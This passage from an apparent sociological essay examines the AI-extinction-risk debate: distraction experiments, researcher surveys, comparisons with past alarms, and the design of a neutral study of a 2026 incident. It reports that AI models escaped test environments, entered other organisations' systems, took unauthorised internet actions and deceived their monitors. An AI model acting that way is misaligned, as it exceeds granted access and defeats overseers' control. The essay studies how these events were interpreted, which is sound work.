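| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
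| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, in May, and the drop narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. In June, with more participants, the same rating rose slightly. Half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so the mismatch might be due to a difference between the countries or to chance.

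Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is fair. Their title makes a stronger claim, but failing to find an effect doesn't prove that there is none. Still, with this many participants, they would probably have noticed a large effect.

The experiments show less about distraction in politics. Participants could give both kinds of harm a ten, but a senator who spends an afternoon on a hearing about extinction can't spend it on one about biased software. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings, which do force a choice, but they based their main conclusion on ratings. They measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, not how legislators spend their time or how foundations spend their money. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals,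 but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

Swoboda and colleagues separate the distraction argument into steps, which helps to show what is still untested. For example, talk of extinction would have to make technology executives more prominent, and their prominence would have to take attention away from present harms. But executives might be prominent for other reasons, or they might talk about present harms because those harms damage their brands. A sociologist could investigate each step with grant records and the minutes of hearings.

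Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about present harms also depends on the questions asked. Participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, but rated the potential impact of both about equally. The question about likelihood covered only the next ten years, so someone who expected a catastrophe in twenty years could have given it the lowest score.

Hoes and Gilardi used a neutral method but not neutral wording. They call the existential risk narrative "largely speculative" and present harms "real and present dangers", though their experiments tested neither description. Announcing the article online, Hoes wrote of "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, calls that phrase "beyond obnoxious" but accepts the result: "The finding remains the finding." The writer, who takes the risk seriously, seems to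 have found the result more credible because Hoes apparently didn't. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present ones.

### Three per cent or 38 per cent?

Surveys of AI researchers seem to produce very different results, so a sociologist who can't measure the risk may struggle to use the researchers' opinions instead.

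O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report a survey by University College London. In June and July 2024 they asked people who had posted AI papers online, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 3,718 answers, which they sorted by hand into about 50 categories. The largest category was malicious use, with 10.6%. Hype had 5.1% and existential risk had 3.4%.

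*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something about as bad.

Both results could come from the same people. For example, 100 researchers might each think that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and is certain to flood the internet with fake videos. They might all name fake videos as their biggest worry, and they would all put the probability of extinction at 10% if asked. One newspaper could then report that extinction is no researcher's biggest worry, and another that every researcher thinks there is a serious chance of it.

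The two surveys agree in part. Grace and colleagues also gave some respondents a list of 11 possible problems and asked how much concern each deserved. False information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. When the researchers ranked the problems by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI whose goals people had set wrongly came seventh. But each problem drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from more than 30% of those asked, a level of concern that researchers can't measure with an open question about one worry.

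The UCL figure also depends on how finely the researchers divided the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these make up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, but some answers may be counted more than once because each could belong to as many as three categories. An answer about terrorists using AI to cause a pandemic would probably have gone under malicious use. But if the categories about AI escaping control are combined, those about people using AI badly should be too, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one kind of bad use.

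In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". Karanam, who was the main coder, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories and that the 3% figure is incomplete, since a larger group worried about control or alignment. But the headline answer doesn't follow from a survey question about people's greatest worry, because they can be concerned about other things too.

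Grace and colleagues' numbers are just as sensitive. When they asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some respondents gave very high numbers. On a broader question about "extremely bad" long-term outcomes, the median was also 5%, but the mean was 9%. So an honest writer could report that AI researchers put the risk at 5%, 9% or 16%. None of these is a probability of extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges that many respondents may have been thinking of outcomes other than extinction.

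The choice of whom to ask can matter more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered an adapted version of the extinction question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend an event about AI risk are presumably more worried than most, but the organisers also changed the question slightly, and AI had advanced since 2023.

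| Source | Who answered | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers posted online | Their one greatest worry | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Grace and colleagues | Authors in leading AI conferences and journals | Probability of extinction or similar | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Grace and colleagues | The same | Probability of an extremely bad outcome | 38% gave at least 10% |
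| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Audience at Harvard | Probability of extinction or similar | Mean 50.5% |

Most of the researchers invited to each of the two large surveys did not take part. AI Impacts puts the UCL response rate at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%. Both figures are correct because they count responses at different stages. The UCL team wrote to 99,516 people, of whom 7.6% started the survey, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% were included in the analysis. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 15% started and 14% finished, and payments of $50 probably raised those rates.

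People who worry about extinction might be more willing to answer questions about it. Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%. This is good evidence that worried volunteers didn't produce the figure. It also means that some respondents may never have considered the question before.

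### How each side uses the figures

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, cites the 38% as part of its evidence for "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe is a significant threat. It describes the survey accurately, but the other 62% gave a probability below 10%. Whether the survey shows a consensus depends on what probability of extinction counts as a significant threat.

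O'Donovan and colleagues call their 3% "a corrective to the 'AI safety' focus on long-term, speculative risks", and want policymakers to concentrate on risks that already concern the public. Yet they criticise Grace and colleagues for treating AI researchers as having privileged access to the truth about the future. If researchers have no such access, their worries can't show that policymakers are focusing on the wrong risk. The 3% does contradict the claim that most AI researchers fear extinction above all.

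A survey measures belief, and AI systems would be no more dangerous if every respondent changed their answer from 5% to 50% tomorrow. Expert belief can still be evidence about the world, and people reasonably trust engineers who say that a bridge is unsafe. But engineers have seen many bridges fall, while AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk can't be checked against any independent measure. Grace and colleagues themselves write that these predictions aren't "a reliable guide to objective truth".

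They have good reasons for saying so. Their respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. In a survey a year earlier, the first date had been 2060. AI Impacts also cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people saw examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace doubts this would happen often with researchers who are used to numbers, but it makes the usual answers seem less reliable.

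Newer figures don't solve the problem. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects personal estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, unless governments regulate AI or developers agree to slow down. Averaging the two would be meaningless because they are estimates of different things. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 AI models one of Grace and colleagues' questions. The models were trained largely on human writing, so they may be repeating estimates from it, just as some human respondents repeat estimates they have read.

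For the same reasons, sociologists should be careful about calling advocates "fringe" or "mainstream". *Big bang, low bar* quotes The Washington Post's 2023 description of the risk as one derived from "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". By November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* described the question as having moved into mainstream scientific and policy debate. Both descriptions might be correct for their dates, but the October 2023 survey makes "fringe" doubtful as a description of researchers' opinions even then. It was rare in 2024 to rank extinction as one's top worry, but common in 2023 to give it a probability of at least 10%. Neither survey measured support for a ban on superintelligence, which is a separate position.

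A view can be both fringe and correct. In the 1920s few American geologists believed that continents move, although they do. But readers usually take "fringe" as a reason to dismiss a view and "mainstream" as a reason to respect it. A sociologist can avoid both words by naming the group, the question and the year, as in "38% of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey". This wording is clumsier, but it also lets readers see that the figure is three years old.

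### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field tried to explain the range of opinion among 111 experts. Some tended to think of AI as a tool that people can control or switch off, while others expected advanced AI to act as an agent that tries to preserve itself. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. A writer who quoted only one of the percentages could therefore make the same group look like believers or sceptics.

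Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with research on AI safety than from disagreement with it. Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find the risk implausible have little reason to learn the terms used to discuss it.

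His own experiment gives the explanation little support. Participants read one of four passages, three of them warnings about AI or other technologies and one an ordinary news story, and their opinions hardly changed. But a few minutes of reading teaches people little, and only 87 participants reached the last part of the survey.

The explanation also isn't symmetrical in Bloor's sense. Field attributes the concerned participants' slightly weaker knowledge of machine learning to their interest in future systems, but suggests that the sceptics are sceptical because of their ignorance. A critic of AI safety could reverse both explanations and fit the same data. Field's sample makes this hard to settle, because only about one in ten participants was a safety researcher, and most of these came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

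### Research to help advocates

Some researchers take the danger as given and ask how to persuade people of it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, begin by asking whether to engage the public on AI's risks and answer that the evidence shows "we should". Their work serves one side, as did Gamson's advice on winning fluoridation referendums.

In October 2025 researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

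This ranking doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous. Someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy could repeat the test and should get the same order. The test has ordinary limits. People said which messages would make them act, but the researchers didn't check whether anyone signed a petition. With three messages per theme, one weak message can lower a theme's rank, as happened with mental health. Some theme also has to come last even if all of them are persuasive, so the ranking can't support Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme". Their abstract says this theme came last in every demographic group, but in their results it was fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

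Their explanation of the ranking does assume that the danger is real. They say that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate an AI takeover to their own lives. The point about exponential growth holds only if AI is improving in the way they expect and the public has failed to grasp it. The point about death fits their own results poorly, because they attribute the strength of the children theme partly to news of teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and those stories are also about death. They hardly consider that people might have heard the argument about extinction and found it unconvincing, although they cite polls in which the public and experts consider catastrophe unlikely.

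Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children to create demand for rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If they are right, worry about present harms could help the campaign against extinction, whereas critics fear that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. A sociologist can record this as a tactic and study whether it works. Companies that oppose such rules can do the same, and could use the same ranking to decide which fears to calm first.

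## How studies of earlier alarms have held up

Nobody can yet check whether sociologists have misjudged the alarm about AI. But sociologists have studied other alarms for decades, and we now know much more about some of the dangers they concerned. We can use that knowledge to check which parts of the older studies were right.

Climate change is the best-documented case. Sociologists and geographers began writing about it around 1990, when scientists already understood the greenhouse effect but were less sure how much of the recent warming people had caused.

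### A geographer among the climate modellers

Demeritt (2001), in *The Construction of Global Warming and the Politics of Science*, examined how scientists came to understand global warming through computer models. He had worked alongside climate scientists at Environment Canada for a year and a half, and he accepted that warming was real.

Demeritt borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Ian Hacking. Some people use the idea of social construction to refute a scientific claim, arguing that it is false and that social causes explain why anyone believed it. Others, including Demeritt, use it to unmask a claim, which means showing the choices and relationships behind it, even though the claim may be true.

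Demeritt's main example was that climate scientists treat a tonne of carbon dioxide the same way wherever it comes from. The physics is correct, but this treatment draws attention away from the difference between "luxury" emissions from burning fuel in rich countries and "survival" emissions from farming in poor ones. He called the scientists' description "not untrue" but partial. He also traced the models to Cold War military funding.

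Demeritt's comments on "flux adjustment" were more provocative. Early models that combined an ocean with an atmosphere tended to drift towards an unrealistic climate, so modellers added artificial corrections to the heat and water passing between the two. He wrote that the corrections made simulations look realistic "by covering up systematic errors" and served "wider social functions".

The climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001), in *A Constructive Deconstruction of Deconstructionists*, agreed that values influence science. He also liked Demeritt's conclusion that scientists should present their knowledge as the best available for now. But he thought much of Demeritt's article was assertion and that it caricatured modellers. He said modellers talked openly about the flaws in their models, so much that politicians had complained to him dozens of times.

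Schneider also defended the modellers' choices on scientific grounds. Demeritt had suggested that social influences helped them prevail over researchers who wanted to predict future warming from past climates. Schneider replied that no past climate had undergone the same combination of changes at the same speed, and that modellers worked on a global scale because most greenhouse gases spread around the world within a year. He wanted sociologists to show how social factors had changed a scientific result and what the result would otherwise have been, which is a good test that Demeritt's article doesn't really pass.

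In his reply, *Science and the Understanding of Science*, Demeritt (2001) said that "construction" didn't mean disbelief, that he hadn't accused anyone of bad faith, and that modellers knew the flaws better than anybody. He argued that flux adjustment gave false confidence to people who used the models' results, and that these users then expected long-range predictions, which modellers tried to supply. Researchers could test this claim by asking the users what they knew about the corrections. The claim is clearer in the reply than in the original, where he wrote about "covering up" errors and should have expected readers to think of deceit.

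By 2007 most of the leading models worked without flux adjustment and still projected substantial warming, so the corrections hadn't produced the main result. Demeritt's point about luxury and survival emissions has held up better, because it never depended on the models being wrong. Governments still argue about who should cut emissions first. A sociologist could ask a similar question about AI. Even if the risk were enormous, for example, it would matter whether talk of a risk to "humanity" draws attention away from the few companies that create the risk and profit from it.

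### Did constructionists help climate denial?

The philosopher Hansson (2020), in *Social constructionism and climate science denial*, investigated whether academics who doubted scientists' claims to knowledge had contributed to climate denial. He searched many bibliographic sources for works in English, German, French, Spanish and the Scandinavian languages, looking for three kinds of evidence:

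- **Usable arguments:** academics had supplied ways of reasoning that deniers could use.
- **Actual support:** academics had themselves expressed opinions that supported denial.
- **Acknowledged influence:** deniers had drawn on the academics' work or asked for their help.

Hansson found many usable arguments, which he considers the weakest evidence. He was surprised by how much actual support he found, mostly from the 1990s. For example, the American sociologist Frederick Buttel and two colleagues wrote in 1990 that the consensus on the greenhouse effect had "raced ahead of the quality and quantity of scientific data". They offered no scientific argument for this, and relied partly on a report by the Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank. In a 1995 handbook, Steven Yearley cited a study linking the climate to the solar cycle, but didn't mention that other scientists had since found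 the sun's effect to be much smaller than that of greenhouse gases.

Hansson discusses seven scholars or groups in detail. He doesn't report how many works he searched or how many of them accepted the climate science, so readers can't tell what share of the field the seven represent. But he says few sociologists were doing research based on the scientific consensus, which makes the seven harder to dismiss as a fringe.

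Hansson also counts some declarations of neutrality as support for denial. In 2003 the anthropologist Mary Douglas and two co-authors wrote that they didn't assume one group's predictions were "inherently more rational or accurate than another's". They may have been describing how to study a policy dispute rather than giving an opinion about physics. If Hansson's reading became standard, a sociologist who set aside whether claims about AI were true could later appear on a list of people who denied the danger.

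Hansson found only a few cases of acknowledged influence, and couldn't determine how extensive it was. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote the introduction to a climate sceptic's book and sat on the board of a sceptical organisation. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how courts and governments use science, reported that a company facing a lawsuit over dioxin had approached her, as had manufacturers of alcohol and asbestos. They asked her to help them resist their opponents' claims to scientific credibility, but not to support any particular claim. She refused. An AI company facing a lawsuit could easily make the same request.

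Demeritt (2006), in *Science studies, climate change and the prospects for constructivist critique*, saw no substantive connections between climate sceptics and scholars who study science, but he thought their arguments were alike. His example is the "hockey stick", a graph of northern hemisphere temperatures over a thousand years. Michael Mann and colleagues produced it by combining evidence from tree rings, ice cores, corals and other sources, which required many disputable judgements. Sociologists of science like to point out such judgements, and the sceptics did so too, while ignoring the other evidence for warming. People with a strong motive to attack a graph can probably think of questioning the judgements behind it without having read sociology, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence.

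*Knowledge politics and post-truth in climate denial* argues that constructivism isn't to blame for denial and can help to explain it.

According to Hansson, academic criticism of climate science dwindled after the 1990s. He suggests that it lost its appeal when corporations and right-wing campaigners took it up. He doubts that new evidence caused the decline, because scientists had reached a consensus by 1988. But the evidence improved after that. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, expected scientists to need a decade or more to detect the human effect unequivocally. In its next full assessment, it found "a discernible human influence on global climate". This finding could have persuaded some critics, but Buttel had already written of "the reality of global environmental problems" in 1993.

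In his earlier work, Buttel argued that global warming gave environmentalists a single justification for many things they already wanted, such as less pollution and more rainforest. He may well be right about this, and it would help explain why they embraced the issue. His mistake was to combine this explanation with unsupported doubts about the science.

An author who tries to prevent such a reading may still fail. Hansson describes Demeritt's 2001 article as "much more critical" of climate science than his earlier work. Hulme (2022), in *Classics in human geography*, calls the same article "a masterclass" in showing how science and politics together shaped the idea of climate change.

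### Studying only the opponents

McCright and Dunlap (2000), in *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem*, applied claims-making analysis to people who denied that global warming was a problem. They searched the websites of 26 conservative American think tanks for documents written between 1990 and 1997, found 278 at 14 of them, and obtained 224. They read 50 to develop their categories, then coded all 224. A document could contain more than one counterclaim. The AI examples in the table are invented.

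| Counterclaim about warming | Documents | Share | A similar claim about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence is weak or wrong | 159 | 71.0% | "Nobody has shown that AI could escape control." |
| Warming would be beneficial | 30 | 13.4% | "Superintelligence would cure cancer." |
| The remedies would do more harm than good | 139 | 62.1% | "A ban would wreck the economy." |

McCright and Dunlap also used Ibarra and Kitsuse's categories of counterrhetoric. They classified accusations that scientists wanted grants as the counterrhetoric of insincerity, and the claim that warming was a myth or scare tactic, which appeared in 41 documents, as the counterrhetoric of hysteria.

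Almost three-quarters of the documents dated from 1997, and most of these appeared shortly before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate limits on emissions. McCright and Dunlap concluded that the think tanks had mobilised against a treaty. Their conclusion is plausible and doesn't depend on whether warming is real. However, they collected the documents from websites in 1998, and few organisations had websites before the mid-1990s, so older documents may have been less likely to be online.

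They said they were providing "needed symmetry", because earlier researchers had mostly analysed the claims of people worried about warming. This is a fair description of what they added to the literature, but their study wasn't symmetrical in Bloor's sense. They treated warming as a fact and commented that some of the documents showed "very little understanding of basic ecology". They attributed the controversy to the conservative movement's power, but didn't ask how far environmental groups' money and connections explained concern about warming.

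They were right about warming, and their counts would be the same if they had been wrong. Their explanation is less well supported. They called the controversy "a direct function of the exercise of power", but they had studied what the think tanks published, not whether it changed anyone's opinion or vote. Readers who already agree with them about the climate may not notice this gap.

The study also provides some evidence on Hansson's question. None of the 224 documents cited any peer-reviewed social science that criticised the IPCC, although such work existed. Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen had argued in 1994 that the IPCC's scientists were interested in research funding, and the think tanks made the same argument, apparently without drawing on her work. But she had at least one later connection to sceptics, as Demeritt mentions that she edited a journal in which several of them published an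 attack on the hockey stick graph.

### Nuclear winter

In the 1980s scientists predicted that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter". When Martin circulated drafts of his 1988 study of the dispute, a prominent critic of the prediction welcomed them, but more than one proponent was hostile. The proponents had more scientific authority but less political power, since their opponents included the US Department of Defense. This fits Martin's view that symmetry helps the side with less scientific authority, but a few people's reactions are weak evidence, and the proponents' hostility doesn't show that he had treated them unfairly.

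Scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be, so we can't judge Martin's study by how the debate turned out. In this respect nuclear winter is more like AI catastrophe than global warming is, because it has never happened and the theory can't be tested directly without a nuclear war.

Even so, scientists can test parts of the prediction. They can measure how high smoke from large fires rises and how much volcanic eruptions cool the planet, and they can connect these measurements using well-established physics. Researchers can also test whether an AI system deceives people in an experiment, but they have no comparably well-tested theory for estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the result.

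### Satanic abuse

Sociologists who doubted the stories about Satanic cults turned out to be right. In 1994 the anthropologist Jean La Fontaine reported to the British government on 84 alleged cases of ritual abuse. She found three in which abusers had used rituals, but no evidence of Satanic worship in any of them. That year, American researchers led by the psychologist Gail Goodman reported that they had collected more than 12,000 accusations. Investigators hadn't confirmed an organised Satanic cult in any of them.

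Best's explanation, that the cult stories fitted worries Americans already had, resembles Buttel's explanation of why environmentalists embraced global warming. Both are plausible, even though only the warming was real. The evidence against the cults' existence was the lack of bodies.

American courts sent people to prison partly on the basis of such stories. Fran and Dan Keller, who ran a day-care centre in Texas, served 21 years before their release in 2013. A sociologist who had good evidence against the stories but stayed strictly neutral about them would have withheld something useful to the Kellers. Withholding judgment about AI catastrophe is easier to defend, because sociologists have no comparable evidence about it.

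### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, while others concluded that the repairs had worked.

The quiet outcome fits both conclusions. Countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries also benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired, and they could fix minor faults as they appeared. The danger was also real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received the wrong estimate of their risk of having a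 baby with Down's syndrome.

A sociologist who called the Y2K alarm a moral panic in 2000 would have needed to know what would have happened without the repairs. Engineers could provide part of the answer, because they had set computers' clocks forward to see what failed and had recorded the faults they found. Someone could use those records to work out which repairs had prevented serious trouble.

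If the world reaches 2035 without an AI catastrophe, people will have the same argument. Campaigners will credit regulation and safety research, while sceptics will say there was never any danger. Records of faults that developers found and corrected will help, but only with dangers that appeared in tests, and nobody can test a system that was never built.

### What carries over to AI

In 2008 the sociologist Constance Lever-Tracy argued that since sociologists can't judge disputes between climatologists and sceptics, they should accept the conclusions of the accredited experts and study the social causes and consequences. Anyone who had followed this advice in 1990 would have avoided Buttel's mistake. The advice works less well for AI, because experts disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe.

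Sociologists could try to narrow who counts as an expert. Demeritt's 2006 article discusses a proposal by Harry Collins and Robert Evans that only people with expertise in the specific question should settle matters of scientific fact. The proposal gives clear grounds for discounting the Oregon petition, in which over 17,000 people rejected the case for catastrophic warming, because its organiser was an eminent solid-state physicist and most of the signatories had no special knowledge of the climate. For AI catastrophe, people also disagree about which expertise is relevant.

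Climate scientists could also measure what they were worried about. They recorded the carbon dioxide in the air and the temperature of the planet, and the physics connecting the two stayed the same while they worked. People who warn about AI are mostly worried about systems that nobody has built. They can test existing systems, but the results can change greatly within months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

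This makes it important to judge a claim by the evidence available at the time. A critic who said in 2023 that AI systems couldn't carry out long tasks on their own may have been right then and wrong by 2026. Likewise, Buttel deserves criticism for disregarding what scientists knew in 1990, but not for not anticipating what they learned later.

The politics of AI may also differ from those of climate science. If Hansson is right, many academics stopped criticising climate science because they disliked their new allies. Scholars who say that talk of AI catastrophe is exaggerated now have allies in the industry's political committees. But those who take the danger seriously are on the same side as laboratory executives, so an academic who wants to avoid corporate allies has no obvious side to join. If many critics of the AI claims softened their views without citing new evidence, that would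 give Hansson's explanation some support.

A sociologist's choice of comparison can also imply a verdict. Introducing the AI dispute with climate denial invites readers to see the sceptics as obstructing science, while starting with the scare over Satanic cults invites them to see the campaigners as hysterical. Describing several alarms with different outcomes is fairer, but the proportion that were false shouldn't be treated as the probability that the alarm about AI is false. Nobody has a complete list of past alarms, and people are more likely to remember disasters and embarrassing mistakes than warnings that led to a routine but useful repair.

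## Designing a neutral study of alignment advocacy

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had got out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its records and disclosed that its Claude models had also entered other organisations' systems during tests. Advocates, laboratories, critics and officials disagreed about what this showed, and a sociologist could study their disagreement almost from the start.

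OpenAI (2026) first called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called it a "warning shot". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, blamed inadequate safeguards and said the story was about OpenAI's "lack of responsibility". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mostly attributed the Claude incidents to a faulty test setup. The sociologist would study these interpretations rather than the computer security.

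### Choosing a question

A neutral study would ask how each group explained the incidents and why some explanations changed, because the answer doesn't depend on how likely an AI catastrophe is. A researcher who instead asks why campaigners exaggerated the incidents is assuming that they did. Asking why critics ignored the warning also means assuming that there was one.

Anthropic is a good case for the second half of the question. In July it said the Claude incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. In September it said they reflected "two forms of misalignment". The models had interpreted evidence selectively to justify their actions, and had kept trying to complete their task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also regretted making "strong claims" in July about what Claude believed, based only on Claude's own statements.

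The constancy premise is unusually safe here because the incidents were over and couldn't have changed between July and September. But the evidence about them changed, because Anthropic had investigated for longer and found a fourth incident. Outside criticism may also have influenced the company. A sociologist can investigate whether the new evidence, the criticism or both influenced the company without deciding which explanation of the incidents is right.

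Sociologists can easily make Anthropic's July mistake with people. A public statement is evidence of what an executive or a campaigner said, but much weaker evidence of what they believed. To assess their sincerity, a sociologist would need other material, such as internal messages disclosed in a lawsuit.

### Collecting the statements

The sociologist needs to collect claims and counterclaims by the same rule. One option is to collect every English-language statement from 21 July to 30 November 2026 that mentions one of the incidents and says what caused it, what it showed or what anyone should do about it. If there are too many, the sociologist can draw a random sample. The search terms should be the names of the organisations involved, because a search for "rogue AI" would over-represent advocates and a search for "misconfiguration" would over-represent critics.

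The choice of incidents also matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a faulty connection can't be the explanation. Omitting this case would make the "faulty test setup" interpretation look stronger than it is. It is safer to include every such incident that a developer or government tester disclosed in the period.

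Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that the American national media mostly used the framing in OpenAI's press release. If two hundred newspapers repeat a press release, that shows how widely it spread, but it is still only one company's interpretation. Sociologists should therefore count original statements and repetitions separately.

Sorting speakers by job is better than sorting them by camp. Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, wrote in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that "we can expect more incidents of this type". Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called it "quite mind-blowing" that the models had autonomously carried out the recent intrusion into his company. Anyone predicting these reactions from the two speakers' positions would probably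 have been wrong.

### Separating events, interpretations and forecasts

The next step is to divide each statement into documented events, interpretations and forecasts. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that this was the first cyberattack "conceived, designed, and executed by AI". It is documented that AI models carried out the attack, but whether they "conceived" it is a matter of interpretation, since Khlaaf denies that they have autonomy or intent. OpenAI's statement that other developers' models "will soon reach comparable capabilities" is a forecast. The phrase "warning shot" is partly an interpretation and partly a forecast, because a warning is about something that hasn't happened yet.

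Sometimes the parties describe the event itself differently. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General says in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, while OpenAI says the model was for internal research only. A sociologist can point out this conflict without having an opinion about catastrophe.

An interpretation can also look like a documented event. According to OpenAI, the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. Klonick, a law professor, mentions the flaw but concludes that they escaped "because someone left the door open". The phrase fits the Claude incidents better, in which someone had left an internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic disclosed those incidents the day after Klonick's article appeared.

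### Coding both sides

The sociologist then codes every statement with the same scheme. It should record what the speaker says about what caused the incident, who was responsible, what evidence there is, what should happen next and what is wrong with people who disagree.

The study needs separate codes for what a speaker says causes the problem and whom the speaker holds responsible. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused OpenAI of developing models that "fail to follow instructions" and deceive the systems that monitor them. Bonta describes the models much as the advocates do and, like Khlaaf, holds the company responsible.

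Researchers should code criticism of opponents the same way on both sides. Klonick uses "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts the industry's grandest claims and so helps to advertise its products. The technology newsletter Platformer ran the headline "A big week for AI denialism". Both writers criticize their opponents' judgment, so both statements should get the same code.

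Critics also accuse OpenAI of different kinds of dishonesty. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, thought the company's announcement looked like the work of its marketing team, and suspected it of showing off how powerful its models were. Bonta called its safety promises deceptive and accused it of concealing how dangerous the models were. A study that coded both views as "OpenAI is dishonest" would hide this disagreement.

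Two people should code the statements separately using a scheme the sociologist published beforehand, with the speakers' names removed where possible. They can measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If they agree on 85% of statements and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. For comparison, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports a kappa of 0.79 for an audit of eight research papers.

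That paper also proposes that researchers scrutinise every safety claim "as though it were false", a rule the sociologist shouldn't copy. It is sensible for engineers deciding whether to release an AI system, but in a study of a dispute it would put the burden of proof only on people who say AI is safe.

### Listing the premises

Since nobody can study claims without assuming some facts, the sociologist should list every factual premise with its source. Some premises are close to matters in dispute. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports Bonta's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Bonta could support this with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which is based on OpenAI's own technical report. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta also called the attack one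 of "80 known incidents".

| Premise | Source | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The models entered Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI | Whether they had intentions |
| The tests lacked some safeguards that OpenAI's public products have | OpenAI | Whether this was negligent |
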